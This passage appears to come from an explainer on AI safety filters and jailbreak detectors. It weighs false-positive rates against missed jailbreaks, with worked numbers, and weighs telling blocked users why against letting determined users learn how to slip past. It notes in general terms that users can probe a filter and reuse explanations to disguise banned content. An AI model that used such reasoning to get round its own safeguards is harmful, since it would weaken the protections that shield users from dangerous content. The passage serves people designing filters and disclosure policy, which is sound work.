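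An updated detector can catch more jailbreaks and still flag just as many harmless messages. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. Retraining the detector reduces the missed jailbreaks from 40 to 3, but if its false positive rate stays at 0.1%, it still flags 999 harmless messages.

The company could instead use some of the improvement to flag fewer harmless messages. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector that was never retrained missed 2% of jailbreaks, so in the same example it would miss 20 jailbreaks and flag 9,990 harmless messages. At a rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector would miss 3 jailbreaks and flag 999 harmless messages. Anthropic used an update to help harmless users when it retrained Claude Fable 5's biology classifier. But people who have learned to avoid a subject won't benefit until they hear that the filter has changed, so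 a company has good reason to announce the improvement.

### Wrongly blocked users and determined misuse

Updating a filter can help harmless users while hindering those determined to evade it. Notices and explanations are harder to design because both groups read them. A scammer can use the same message that helps a nurse correct her caption to learn which part of an advertisement to disguise.

The strongest argument for telling users more is that most people blocked by a filter may have done nothing wrong, and they often give up after one attempt. Explanations appear to reduce later removals on Reddit, and guidance before posting left more acceptable posts online. People who know that a filter acted can also report its mistakes. Determined users need this information less because they can test the filter themselves, so failing to disclose a block tends to mislead the people least able to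 test for it.

The case for telling people less is strongest where one success could do great harm. An exact explanation can save a determined user several attempts. The rise in moderators' removals during the Post Guidance trial suggests that some people will use even a well-meant explanation to get past the software while still breaking the rule. For the most dangerous requests, a delay of a few weeks may help if it gives the company time to find the weakness and update the filter.

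Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 messages, 900 of them harmless. A detailed explanation would help 500 of the harmless users get what they need, but it would also let 10 more harmful messages through. The explanation is worth giving if one harmful message does less damage than 50 mistaken blocks. Crude language in a video caption almost certainly does less damage than that, but practical help with a biological weapon does more, so in that case the company should say that it blocked the request and name the general subject without revealing how the filter detected it.
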